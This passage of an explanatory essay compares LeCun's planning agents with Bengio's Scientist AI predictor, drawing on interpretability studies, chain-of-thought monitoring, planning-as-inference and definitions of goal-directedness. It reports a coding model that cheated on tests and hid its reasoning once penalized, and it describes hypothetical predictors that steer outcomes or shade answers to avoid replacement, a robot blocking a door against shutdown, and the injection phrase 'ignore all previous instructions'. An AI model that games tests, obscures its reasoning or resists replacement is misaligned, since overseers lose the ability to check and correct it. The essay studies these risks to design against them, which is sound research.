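4. Training adjusts the policy so that its probabilities match those shares.
5. The improved policy guides the next search.

If p(a) is the policy's probability for move a and π(a) is the search's share of visits, training reduces

loss = −Σ π(a) × ln p(a)

Suppose the policy gives a queen sacrifice a probability of 5 per cent, but the search finds that the sacrifice wins and gives it 80 per cent of the visits. Training pushes the policy toward 80 per cent, so the network then tends to suggest the sacrifice without searching. MuZero, a later DeepMind system, works similarly but searches in a learned model of the game.

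LeCun proposes the same step for his agent. The planner finds a good action â(t) for state s(t), and training adjusts the Mode-1 policy A to bring its output A(s(t)) closer to â(t). He describes the resulting skill as "compiled" into the policy.

The cost function affects this training only through the actions the planner chose. Suppose the office robot's policy learned from plans made when wet squares carried no penalty. If the designers raise the penalty to 10, a planner takes the detour at once, but the policy keeps crossing the wet floor until the designers run the planner with the new cost and retrain the policy. In LeCun's design, the cost module still scores the states the robot visits in Mode-1, so anyone who checks the record could easily find the mistake, because the first wet square would score 13 points instead of 3.

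Editing the cost function still has some effect if the policy only proposes plans for a shorter search. Suppose the policy proposes routes at random, the planner picks the lowest-cost one, and only one proposal in a hundred is the detour. The planner then has about a 10 per cent chance of considering the detour with 10 proposals, 63 per cent with 100, and 95 per cent with 300. LeCun's claim that designers can steer a system by editing its cost function therefore becomes weaker as developers replace search with learned proposals to save time.

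### A search that nobody wrote

A system may still search after its explicit search is removed. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) considered networks that learn to search internally. They call a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in well but isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching for a good shape. They call a trained network that meets the definition a mesa-optimizer, from the Greek for "below", because another optimizer, the training process, produced it.

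A mesa-optimizer's objective is learned, not written by developers, and training keeps whatever objective led to good results. After training, the network's output no longer depends on the objective the developers used, so editing the reward function would do nothing. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. It may learn to look for doors or for red things, and its behaviour in training would be the same either way. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, an agent that had learned to look for red things would skilfully go to the wrong place.

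They also offered a simple model of when training should favour an internal search. Let P be the total optimization that training can apply, measured in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining options. If the network must handle N situations that each need a different policy, the optimization available for each one is

(P − f(x)) / N + x

where x is the search the network does when it runs and f(x) is what it costs training to build that ability. Suppose P is 10,000 and f(x) = x². With 10 situations, the best x is 5, which is tiny beside the 998 bits per situation that come from training. With 100 situations, search supplies 50 bits and training 75. From 200 situations on, it pays to spend everything on the ability to search. The choice of f is arbitrary, and the model ignores how much different situations have in common, but it explains why varied tasks might produce internal search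 even if no developer wants it.

Hubinger and colleagues thought hard-coding the search might reduce this pressure, because the network would then only have to supply the objective. This favours LeCun's design over a policy trained end to end. But the remaining learned parts could still contain optimizers, and a commenter on *Safety Implications* suspected that every module would benefit from one.

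### Look-ahead in a chess network

Learned look-ahead was mostly theory in 2019, but researchers have since found it in networks that play games. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied Leela's policy network with the external search switched off. The network still rates above 2600 on the chess site Lichess without it. They selected 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker one didn't, then looked for information about the player's second move, the one after the opponent's reply.

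In one test, they ran the network on a puzzle and replaced its activations for a single square with those from a slightly altered position. Doing this to the square where the later move would land reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to cut a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. For the most influential of the unrelated squares, the average reduction was 0.55. They also found an attention head, a component that moves information between squares, which often carried information from the later move's square back to the first move's. Setting one number in this head to zero, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network, substantially damaged the answer in more than a tenth of the puzzles. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, to predict the later move. It was right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per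 cent for a probe on an untrained network.

The second and third results are convincing together because a probe alone could pick up information that the network never uses. But look-ahead is especially useful in the puzzles tested, and Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play, so they couldn't say whether the network compared alternatives. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that it does. In puzzles with two promising lines, disrupting the squares of one line often made the network choose the other. Cruz also found traces of moves up to the seventh in the sequence, counting both players' moves, although the probe's accuracy there was low.

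Leela's network learned from the results of tree search, so it isn't surprising that it looks ahead, but it doesn't reproduce that search exactly. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off which move each layer would choose if it were the last. In many puzzles a middle layer would have chosen the right move, sometimes an immediate checkmate, but the network's final choice was different. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles. The usual tests showed look-ahead working normally in them, but later layers shifted the choice toward safer play, and in 68 per cent of cases the network preferred a quiet move.

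Sandmann and colleagues then ran Leela's training search on the same positions, and it put an average of 93.1 per cent of its visits on the correct move. An engineer who audited only the search would have found almost nothing wrong, although the policy trained to copy it failed every puzzle. The positions had probably never come up in training. When the researchers adjusted the activations so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 per cent of them. Running the full engine with enough search also recovered the right moves, which supports LeCun's preference for planning in unfamiliar situations. Here the learned habit favoured caution, but another network's habits could just as easily override a safe plan.

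Explaining a single decision of such a network still takes a lot of work. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained replacement components for every layer of a newer Leela network to break its activations into simpler features. Three chess players rated how consistently each feature responded to the same thing, and gave these features about 4 out of 5, compared with 2 for the network's ordinary neurons. In one position, the network gave a pawn capture a probability of 35.8 per cent and a checkmate in one move only 28.8 per cent. Lin and colleagues traced this to the network giving too much weight to defences that involved one of its own pawns. A search log would have shown the checkmate immediately. But in positions without a forced win, the log would mostly contain scores from Leela's value network, and explaining those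 takes the same kind of work.

### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

Sokoban is a puzzle in which an agent pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable. DeepMind researchers had trained a network to play it by plain reinforcement learning, without a world model or a search to copy. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) showed in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* that an agent of this type plans anyway. By applying probes to its activations, they could predict which way it would later push a box off each square. The planned routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and changed when they ran into an obstacle.

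Bush and colleagues then edited the agent's plans in levels with a short and a long route, adding numbers to the activations to mark the short route as unused. When they edited the network's last layer, the agent took the long route in 98.8 per cent of trials and pushed a box along the long route in 80.6 per cent, compared with 27.8 and 4.1 per cent for random edits of the same size.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) could predict a similar network's actions about 50 steps ahead. They also noticed that the agent sometimes walked in circles at the start of a level, which gave the network more time to compute before it had to push a box. Training had encouraged this habit because it led to better plans.

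Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) give the most complete account in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. They labelled the network's 96 channels by hand and found that 59 of them store the planned routes. Erasing what those channels had stored from the previous step lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, while erasing the other 37 lowered it by 10.5 per cent. They describe the network as a mesa-optimizer whose learned values differ from its training reward. The reward subtracted 0.1 for every step, but the stored routes do not record their length. The agent usually takes the shorter route only because the internal search, which grows routes a few squares at a time, completes it first. The researchers used this knowledge to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

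This is good evidence for Bengio's claim that a system can be an optimizer without a visible search procedure. It is weaker evidence that the network has a goal in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, because the preference for short routes comes from how the search works rather than from a stored objective. The difference was also harmless here. The study also shows that a policy's plans aren't always hidden, because the researchers could redirect the next action in 88 per cent of cases by changing the channels for box and agent movements. But this is a small network for a simple game with a visible grid, and 21 of its channels still have no label after years of study by several teams.

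### Search written out in words

A reasoning language model is somewhere between a planner and a policy. Before it answers, it writes a chain of thought, in which it may try an approach, detect a mistake and start again. Sandmann and colleagues compare this to chess. The model acts as a policy that guides a search through possible chains of thought, and reinforcement learning trains it to produce successful ones more readily. People can read the resulting text, unlike an embedding.

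A chain of thought is only useful for inspection if it reflects what determined the answer. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it does, and monitorable if a reader can detect bad behaviour from it. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic measured faithfulness in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favours one answer. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 per cent of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent.

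Results on monitorability are better. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI had a second model look for cheating by a model that was learning to write code. The second model caught 95 per cent of the cheating when it could read the chain of thought, and 60 per cent when it saw only the actions. The tasks probably explain the difference from Anthropic's result. A model can follow a hint without writing anything about it, but getting around a set of tests takes several steps that are easier to work out in text.

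The OpenAI team also tried penalizing the model for thoughts about cheating. After enough training, it still cheated but no longer wrote about it. This is a Goodhart effect with the text as the measure, so developers who want the text to stay informative have to avoid penalizing the model for what it writes there. The same would apply to a planner if its developers trained it until its logs looked harmless. Both studies used models from early 2025, so the percentages may be very different for current models.

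Language models can also plan without writing the plan down. Anthropic researchers reported in 2025 that Claude 3.5 Haiku represented a possible rhyme word before it began a line of rhyming verse. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) reproduced this kind of planning in open models. Methods that work on a model's main stream of activations succeeded for recalled facts but all failed for planning, so a developer relying on them would have missed the plan. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) found that a probe can often decode information about later words from places that have no effect on what the model writes, so a developer could also mistake unused information for a plan. Places that do have an effect appeared only in certain model sizes and families. Choosing a rhyme is a very short plan, though, and these results don't show that a model could carry out a long project without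 writing parts of it down.

### Readable search and stronger search

A developer can limit how many candidates an explicit planner considers or how far ahead it plans, and can check that the program respects the limit. But whoever runs the program can also raise the limit without retraining, which supports Bengio's worry about strong optimization.

More search doesn't always produce a stronger system. *Look Ahead* (2026) added search to an already trained robot policy in the Push-T task. The combination succeeded more often than the policy alone, but larger search trees didn't consistently help. Searching only when the policy's plan looked unpromising saved time without reducing success. As with the intermediate targets in *Aim Short to Reach Far*, the search's target or starting point mattered more than its size.

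Training does not set a firm limit on what a policy can do either. A Sokoban network of this type solved 4.7 per cent more levels when it received the first image ten times before acting. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the strength of the connections that extend its routes by 1.4, it solved a level on a 40 by 40 board, although it had trained only on 10 by 10 boards. So people can also strengthen an internal search after training, but no setting shows how far it searches or what objective it uses. On this point the evidence supports LeCun, because inspectors can at least verify the size of an explicit search.

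A planner also finishes its plan before it acts. If somebody had read the dish robot's chosen plan, they would have seen eight dishes going into the bin and could have stopped the robot, even though the cost function was wrong. This check works here because the plan is short and its predicted states are easy to read. If the predicted states were embeddings, a person would need another network to translate them and would have to trust that the translation included the bin.

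## Whether probabilistic inference is goal-directed optimization

Bengio's predictor also optimizes something. Its training brings its answers closer to the posterior, the probabilities that Bayes' rule gives by combining a prior belief with the data. Bengio and colleagues describe the training objective as a divergence from the posterior, which is zero only when the answers match the posterior. For example, if the posterior probability that a plate will break is 0.9, an answer of 0.5 has a KL divergence of 0.51 nats from it, and an answer of 0.8 has a divergence of 0.04 nats.

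Bengio's predictor can also search while it runs. For a hard question, a component called the Explainer generates intermediate statements, like the steps of a proof sketch, and the predictor averages over them. This design seems to confirm LeCun's remark that nothing useful works without an objective. If reducing a divergence counts as pursuing a goal, the predictor has a goal too.

### A planner written as a predictor

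A formal result called planning as inference makes the puzzle sharper. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, adds a yes-or-no variable to the model of the world, which here can be called "success". The probability of success falls exponentially as a plan's cost rises. Bayes' rule then gives

p(plan | success) ∝ p(plan) × exp(−cost / T)

where ∝ means "is proportional to", p(plan) is the plan's probability beforehand, and T is a temperature. Levine has no T and scales the rewards instead, which has the same effect. The table shows three plans that were equally likely beforehand.

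| Plan | Cost | T = 10 | T = 1 | T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 39% | 72% | over 99.99% |
| B | 2 | 35% | 27% | under 0.01% |
| C | 5 | 26% | 1% | almost 0% |
| KL from the even prior | | 0.01 nats | 0.45 nats | 1.10 nats |

At T = 0.1, a predictor asked which plan the robot followed, given that it succeeded, outputs the plan a planner would choose. The last row shows the optimization strength, which rises as the temperature falls.

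The link also works in the other direction. Let q be any way of choosing plans at random. *Planning under Uncertainty to Goal Distributions* (2020) includes a short proof that minimizing q's divergence from p(plan | success) is equivalent to minimizing

average cost / T + KL(q ‖ p(plan))

At T = 1, always choosing plan A gives 1 + 1.10 = 2.10, and choosing evenly among the plans gives 2.67 + 0 = 2.67. The posterior in the table gives 1.32 + 0.45 = 1.77, the lowest possible total. Developers make the same trade-off when they add a KL penalty to reinforcement learning.

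Turning a planner into a predictor doesn't repair its cost function. Under the dish robot's first cost function, loading the dishwasher cost 12 and throwing the dishes away cost 2. With an even prior and T = 1, the posterior probability of throwing them away is 99.995 per cent. A prior learned from recordings of people would help, because people hardly ever throw dishes away. If that action has a prior probability of one in a million and loading has nearly all the rest, its posterior probability drops to 2 per cent. But halving T to 0.5 raises it to 99.8 per cent, so a modest change in temperature can outweigh a very strong prior.

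In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed building the predictor partly with GFlowNets, networks that learn to sample objects in proportion to a reward. They note that changing a GFlowNet's temperature can turn it into an approximate optimizer, and that sampling high-probability plans "might mimic reward maximization".

Planning and inference match exactly only if actions have predictable results. Suppose a safe plan always has a loss of 3, while a risky one has a loss of 0 one time in ten and 6 otherwise. The risky plan is worse on average, at 5.4, but at T = 1 it gets 67 per cent of the posterior. Conditioning on a plan's success also makes it more likely that the plan was lucky, so a predictor that simply conditions on success favours gambles. Levine avoids this by holding the world's probabilities fixed during the inference. In *MDP Planning as Policy Inference*, Tolpin (2026) averages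 each policy's results before taking the exponential, which here gives the safe plan 92 per cent.

*What type of inference is planning?* (Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues, 2024) concludes that planning is a distinct type of inference. Ordinary inference about plans rewards uncertainty about both actions and outcomes, whereas planning rewards only uncertainty about outcomes. The paper finds that the usual types of inference work well for planning only when chance plays a small part. A plain posterior is therefore not quite a planner in an uncertain world, and the difference makes its answers riskier to carry out.

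### Putting the goal in the prior

Active inference, a theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, treats action as inference. When a system's observations differ from what its model predicts, it can revise the model or act to change what it observes. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) describes preferred outcomes as prior beliefs, so the system's goals are expressed as probabilities. A dish robot of this kind would assign a high prior probability to observing a clean table, then infer the actions that make that observation likely.

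In *Message passing-based inference in an autoregressive active inference agent* (2025), the probability of an action is a prior multiplied by an exponential term, as in Levine's formula. The exponent contains the expected free energy, which rises with an action's expected costs and falls with the information the action is expected to bring. Nuijten and van de Laar (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, show that this kind of planning can use the same minimization as perception and learning. The information terms they added led their agents to seek information.

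Calling something a posterior doesn't show that it is free of goals, because if somebody puts a preference in the prior, correct inference will produce goal-directed actions. Bengio and colleagues therefore require that the prior and the data serve only as evidence about the world. Their guarantee doesn't cover a prior designed to steer the answers toward harm.

Goals can also enter less obviously, through information-seeking. Bengio's group would let a system look things up or run code if doing so reduces its error on the current question. In active inference, this is already purposeful action. A database lookup is harmless, but an experiment changes the world, and the easiest way to get a clear result may be to tamper with the instrument. The 2025 proposal discusses this risk and suggests excluding such tampering from the experiments the system may consider.

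### When only the consequences change

Inference still differs from planning, because it fits an answer to a target that the evidence has already fixed, while planning selects an output for its effects. "Predict accurately" can describe either. If developers score a traffic forecaster on a fixed set of past days, it can't improve its score by changing the traffic. But if its objective is to be accurate over the coming years, it can also do better by making traffic easier to predict, perhaps by recommending a road closure. Bengio and colleagues warned of this general problem with long-term accuracy in 2025.

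One way to distinguish probabilistic inference from goal-directed optimization is to keep the question and the evidence the same and change only the answer's consequences. Suppose the posterior probability that a dish will break is 0.98. In one house, the owner replaces the predictor if its answer is above 0.9, and in another, nothing happens. A predictor that only fits the posterior outputs 0.98 in both houses, while a system that chooses its answers to avoid replacement outputs 0.89 in the first.

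This test fails when an answer affects the event it predicts. If a forecast that a bank will collapse frightens the bank's customers, the correct forecast depends on how they react, so even an honest predictor has to account for its own effects. More than one forecast may also be correct, because a calm forecast and an alarming one can each cause the outcome it predicts.

Bengio and colleagues examine this problem with a number that starts at 0 and moves up or down by 1 at each step. The predictor outputs the probability of a move up, and any probability it outputs between 0.25 and 0.75 becomes the true one. Every forecast in that range is accurate, so the predictor can steer the number without losing accuracy. It can bring the number to 3 by outputting 0.75 whenever the number is below 3 and 0.25 whenever it is above. Nobody could detect this by checking its forecasts against the results.

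Their formal test swaps futures that the prior treats as equally likely, without changing anything in the past. Here it swaps up with down, and so z with −z. A predictor Q that passes must satisfy

Q(up | z) = 1 − Q(up | −z)

The steering predictor outputs 0.75 at both 2 and −2, so it fails the rule that the two outputs must add up to 1. The exact posterior always passes such tests because it is a ratio of prior probabilities, and swapping equally likely futures changes neither the numerator nor the denominator.

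But a predictor that steers toward 0 gives 0.25 at 2 and 0.75 at −2, and it passes. The test can only detect a preference between outcomes that some swap exchanges, and swapping each number with its negative leaves 0 unchanged. In a second version, the numbers form a circle and a random shift after deployment decides where the count starts. This makes the numbers interchangeable, so a predictor that passes can't steer toward any of them. Bengio and colleagues don't analyse how many such symmetries exist in the real world for a given kind of harm. They present the rule as a specification, not as a practical test for a finished system. A useless predictor that always gives the same answer would also pass.

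### What counts as an agent

Whether a predictor counts as an agent could be settled by any of several definitions. Bengio and colleagues define agency by three properties, each a matter of degree: intelligence (the ability to acquire and use knowledge), affordances (the actions open to a system) and goal-directedness (preferring one outcome to another when nothing else distinguishes them). They argue that the dangers they describe require all three. Their Scientist AI is meant to have plenty of intelligence, very limited affordances and no goals.

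They count a chess program as goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing, but not a classifier trained with the standard objective, log likelihood. If the evidence gives a plate a 30 per cent chance of breaking, the best answer under that objective is 0.3. But they say a classifier has a preference if its developers give one class double weight. If "breaks" counts double, the best answer rises to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.7), or 0.46. That criterion seems too broad as a warning sign. The classifier exaggerates the risk by the same amount whatever people do with the answer, so it is biased without steering towards any outcome.

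According to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, people are justified in attributing goals to a system if doing so helps them predict its behaviour, regardless of its inner workings. For example, people can predict a chess program's moves far better by assuming it is trying to win than by using a description of its circuits.

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object that a rock of the right size can block a pipe perfectly by accident. They define agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. The rock is not an agent by this definition, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider. In their main example, a mouse on ice slips the wrong way a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9, so going right gets the cheese 70 per cent of the time. If the experimenters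 lower that probability to 0.1 and the mouse learns of it, the mouse goes left.

On this definition, a thermostat isn't an agent. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat keeps switching the cooler on when the room is cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent. Similarly, a learned policy usually can't adapt once training has ended, but training would have produced a different policy for a different world. A planner can adapt without retraining, as soon as its world model reflects the change.

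The definition can also reveal influence that a simple diagram of a system misses. Kenton and colleagues discuss a recommender that maximizes clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions. An earlier analysis concluded that it has no incentive to change those opinions. But developers may have built the user model from records of how people responded to past recommendations. In that case, the model and then the recommendations would change if people became easier to influence, so the system would count as influencing users in a goal-directed way.

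MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a number. They start with a utility function U, and for a single decision they predict that a system will choose action a with a probability proportional to

exp(β × U(a))

This is Levine's formula with β in place of 1/T and an even prior. The method adjusts β until the prediction fits the observed behaviour as well as possible, then measures how much better that prediction is than one that assumes random choices. A mouse that goes toward the cheese 80 per cent of the time scores 0.19 nats, one that always goes toward it scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident.

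A system that can't affect an outcome scores zero for goal-directedness toward it. MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if an agent can affect next week only through tomorrow's state, it is at least as goal-directed toward tomorrow's state as toward next week's. A tester therefore doesn't always have to wait for the final outcome. But every deterministic policy gets the maximum score for goal-directedness toward its own actions, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it writes would reveal very little.

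The table applies the definitions to a classifier that predicts whether plates break, a network that rates chess moves, and the dish robot's planner.

| Definition | Plate classifier | Chess-move rater | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio's three ingredients | No goal, few affordances | Lacks a goal until its ratings select moves | Has all three |
| Dennett: a goal helps predict it | No | Yes, once somebody plays its top choice | Yes |
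| Kenton and colleagues: it adapts | No | Only through retraining, if at all | Yes, without retraining |
| MacDermott and colleagues: score toward outcomes | Zero if nobody acts on its answers | Zero in a notebook, high in a game | High |

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In one of their examples, a mouse ends up in a black hole whichever way it goes, so random movement looks the same as pursuing the hole. This is not a serious problem, since the mouse's choices make no difference. Their objection about how specifically to describe a goal is stronger. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese or relief from hunger, and its behaviour may fit all three. They conclude that a goal-directedness score measures only how well a formal model fits a system. They add that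 the calculations become intractable when several agents influence one another.

For safety, though, developers often don't need to know the exact goal. They can ask whether a system's outputs would change if those outputs had different effects. But they have to choose which effects to vary, and a hidden goal may concern one that nobody thought of.

### A chess rater that starts to play

The middle column of the table suggests an objection to Bengio's distinction between predictors and agents. A network that classifies chess moves by quality seems to be a harmless predictor. If someone relabels its outputs as moves and plays the one with the highest rating, the same network is now a chess player. The network has not changed, so the distinction seems to depend on a label.

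MacDermott and colleagues' measure appears to support the objection. Suppose a player has 30 legal moves at each turn, exactly one of which is best, and the network always rates that one highest. If the player makes the top-rated move for 40 turns, those choices score up to 40 × ln 30, or 136 nats, toward winning. If the ratings are only recorded and never used to choose moves, the score is zero.

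The best reply is to suppose that people play the lowest-rated move instead. A network that only estimates how good each move is would still rate the best move highest, so it would lose. A system that chose its ratings in order to win would rate the best move lowest, so that people would play it. With the first network, the goal of winning was in the rule "play the highest-rated move", and people can reverse or remove that rule without the network changing its ratings to compensate.

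A frozen chess player that learned by reinforcement learning wouldn't adapt on the spot either, so the comparison has to include training, as Kenton and colleagues recommend. If developers trained the rater on a fixed collection of positions and verdicts, retraining it under the new rule would give the same ratings. If they rewarded it for games won with its ratings, retraining would turn the ratings upside down. Two networks could therefore rate every move identically today and still differ in whether their ratings come from the evidence or from what the ratings achieve. (The training of Bengio's predictor has to keep it on the side of the evidence.)

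This reply holds for the network, but not for the combination of network and rule, which is a chess player. Like any search, the combination favours moves that the network overrates. People also tend to use predictions in the most obvious way. If they ask which code would make a robot succeed and then install the answer, the effect on the world is nearly the same whether or not anyone calls the code a prediction.

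### The optimization that matters for safety

LeCun is right that a useful predictor needs an objective, but having one doesn't make it a planner. The hazards Bengio describes come from selecting outputs for their effects. A predictor also optimizes when it moves its answer from 0.5 toward 0.98 to match the evidence, but causing an effect in the world, such as a blocked kitchen door, wouldn't bring that answer closer to the posterior.

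However, the hazard can return depending on what the predictor is asked. For the dish robot, blocking the door had a cost of 13, and letting itself be switched off had a cost of 46. If a predictor is asked to infer the robot's plan given that the plan has a low cost, with a uniform prior and T = 1, it assigns almost all the probability to blocking the door. The predictor doesn't benefit from a blocked door, but anyone who carries out its answer will still block the door.

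Whether a method is called "inference" or "optimization" therefore doesn't determine whether it is safe. Developers need to know whether anything selects outputs by their consequences, and how strongly. That selection can happen in a planner's search, a query that assumes success, a rule that acts on the top rating, or training that rewards results. Developers can estimate its strength in the first three cases. Training is harder to check, because a network trained only to match a fixed posterior might still contain an internal search that optimizes for something else.

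## How Bengio's group trains a predictor with no stake in outcomes

A network can pick up goals from its training text or from the rewards used in training. In their 2026 paper on the Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues try to prevent both. They convert the text into statements about the world before training, and they forbid any training signal that depends on the effects of the predictor's answers. They then argue that a dangerous predictor is very unlikely to arise by accident.

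### Who said it and whether it is true

A language model learns to reproduce sentences, so if a novel contains a robot that pleads not to be switched off, the model learns to write such pleas in similar contexts. In Bengio's design, software first turns the plea into a record that the novelist wrote it, with the source and date. The predictor is then trained to explain why somebody would write it. The plea serves as evidence about novelists and their readers, and training doesn't reward the predictor for producing pleas.

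In a step they call contextualization, Bengio and colleagues sort records into factual observations, such as direct measurements, program outputs and proven theorems, and communication acts, which cover nearly everything else people write. For example, the Flat Earth Society states on a 2025 web page that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. A record that the society made this claim is true whether or not the claim itself is true.

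The truth of the claim becomes a latent variable, something the predictor never observes and has to estimate. For every record of the form "A wrote X", the design requires "X is true" to be among the explanations the predictor considers. Suppose a manufacturer's website states that its plates survive a fall of one metre, and that the manufacturer would write this with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.6 if it were false. Starting from even odds, the probability that the claim is true becomes

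0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 60%

If fifty shops copy the sentence without testing a plate, the probability that it is true stays at 60 per cent, because the copies are equally likely whether it is true or false. A language model, by contrast, would learn the sentence better with every copy. If a laboratory then reports the same result, the probability rises to 93 per cent, assuming the laboratory would report it with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.1 if it were false.

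The method also offers some protection against attacks. As LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* explains, the words "ignore all previous instructions" enter the system only as the fact that someone wrote them. An attacker could still try to fool the software that separates facts from claims. Mistakes there are serious because the predictor treats factual observations as certain, so no later evidence can lower their probability. The boundary between facts and claims isn't settled either. Bengio and colleagues want published scientific theories recorded as claims, but they give "The Earth orbits the Sun" as an example of a fact.

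A subtler problem is how the predictor interprets "X is true". Outside science and mathematics, it rarely sees factual statements whose truth is known, so it might learn to read the phrase as "well-informed people say X". The two readings differ only when well-informed people are wrong, which is when an honest predictor would be most useful. Bengio and colleagues reply that the correct reading explains the data more compactly, because a single fact can account for measurements, translations and conflicting reports together. This is plausible, but only experiments can settle it, and Bengio's group suggests comparing the predictor's answers across paraphrases, translations and pairs of questions that differ only in form. When someone asked Bengio which part of the plan might prove hardest, during his November 2025 talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, he named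 a drift in these meanings.

The predictor still learns about human goals despite contextualization. Bengio and colleagues note that it can still work as a language model if asked how likely a text is to continue with a particular word. It could therefore imitate a schemer on request. They claim that it won't scheme when asked a factual question.

### Direct answers and averaged answers

The predictor, Q, can answer a question y about a situation x at once, as an ordinary network does. Alternatively, the Explainer proposes statements z that bear on the question, and the predictor averages over whether they are true:

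Q(y | x) ≈ Σ Q(z | x) × Q(y | x, z)

Suppose the question is whether a plate will break if the dish robot drops it into the bin, and the Explainer suggests that this depends on whether the bin is empty. The predictor gives a 70 per cent chance that the bin is empty. It puts the chance of a break at 95 per cent in an empty bin and 30 per cent in one full of soft rubbish. The weighted average is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.3, or about 76 per cent. If the predictor answers 90 per cent when asked directly, training penalizes the inconsistency.

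People can read and check each proposed statement. Each statement also has a probability that enters the final calculation, unlike the steps in a language model's chain of thought. But the 95 per cent figure still comes from a network whose workings nobody can read.

### What training may not reward

A predictor rewarded for future accuracy could gain by influencing the events it predicts, as the traffic forecaster could by recommending a road closure. LawZero compares this to a footballer who predicts that his own team will lose and then plays badly on purpose.

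Consequence-invariant training excludes any signal that rewards, penalizes, ranks or selects a predictor because of what its answers cause or are predicted to cause. Developers therefore can't use reinforcement learning from users' approval, or choose between saved versions of a network by their accuracy after release.

Forecasting consequences is still allowed. If the predictor gives a 98 per cent chance that a dish will break, someone can ask how likely the owner is to replace the predictor after hearing that number. Training may correct this second forecast if it differs from the posterior, but it may not change the 98 per cent to avoid the replacement. Bengio and colleagues suggest a training loss with two parts:

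J = J_past(explanations) + J_future(forecasts, with explanations held fixed)

The first part fits explanations to the dataset. The second trains forecasts that build on those explanations, but the program treats the explanations as constants, so a forecast can't alter the predictor's account of the past. Bengio and colleagues haven't yet shown that this construction satisfies their formal symmetry rule, which swaps equally likely futures.

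The predictor also has to treat its own announced answer as an action rather than evidence. A weather service's announcement of a 90 per cent chance of rain is evidence of rain because the service has looked at the clouds. If someone sets the announcement to 90 per cent regardless of the weather, it is no longer evidence of rain, but people still take umbrellas. Researchers in causal inference write the second case as do(announcement = 0.9). In Bengio's design, such an intervention may change the predictor's forecasts about the future but not its beliefs about the past.

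### Forecasts that make themselves true

When an announcement affects the event it is about, an announced probability q is consistent if the predictor would still give it after taking the announcement into account:

q = Q(y | x, do(announcement = q))

Suppose the bank whose customers react to forecasts has a 5 per cent chance of collapsing if the announced chance is below 30 per cent. If the announced chance is 30 per cent or more, customers rush to withdraw their money, and the chance of collapse becomes 90 per cent. Both 5 and 90 per cent are consistent answers. In other cases, no answer is consistent. If drivers avoid a road whenever the announced chance of a jam is above 50 per cent, a jam might have a 20 per cent chance after such a warning and an 80 per cent chance otherwise. The best available announcement is about 50 per cent, which is wrong by 30 points.

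The two answers about the bank can't be ranked by accuracy. If the predictor picked one, it would be choosing between futures, so the design leaves the choice to the scaffold, whose code must follow explicit rules that people have audited. One permitted rule is to prefer the consistent answer with the lower predicted risk of harm, which here means announcing 5 per cent.

That rule is a small planner with a written cost function. Choosing between two candidates is a very weak search, but the effects of repeated choices can add up. In the moving-number example from the previous section, every forecast between 0.25 and 0.75 comes true, so code that always picks the safest forecast steers the number at every step. Bengio and colleagues accept this because anyone can inspect the rule. Its designers still have to define harm, as the designers of LeCun's system would. For example, a calm forecast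 protects the bank but not the customers who would have withdrawn their savings in time.

### A bound on dangerous predictors

Training stops before the predictor matches the posterior exactly, so Bengio and colleagues ask how likely it is to produce a dangerous predictor. The designers specify a harmful event, such as the system escaping human oversight. They compare its probability if the predictor runs behind its guardrail with its probability if the predictor never answers anything. A predictor counts as dangerous if running it raises the event's log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the event's probability, by more than a limit the designers set. An increase in probability from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, for example, raises the log-odds by 2.3.

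These probabilities come from the posterior. If the dataset contains no sign of some hazard, a predictor that misses it doesn't count as dangerous. The bound also doesn't cover deliberate misuse or isolated accidental errors.

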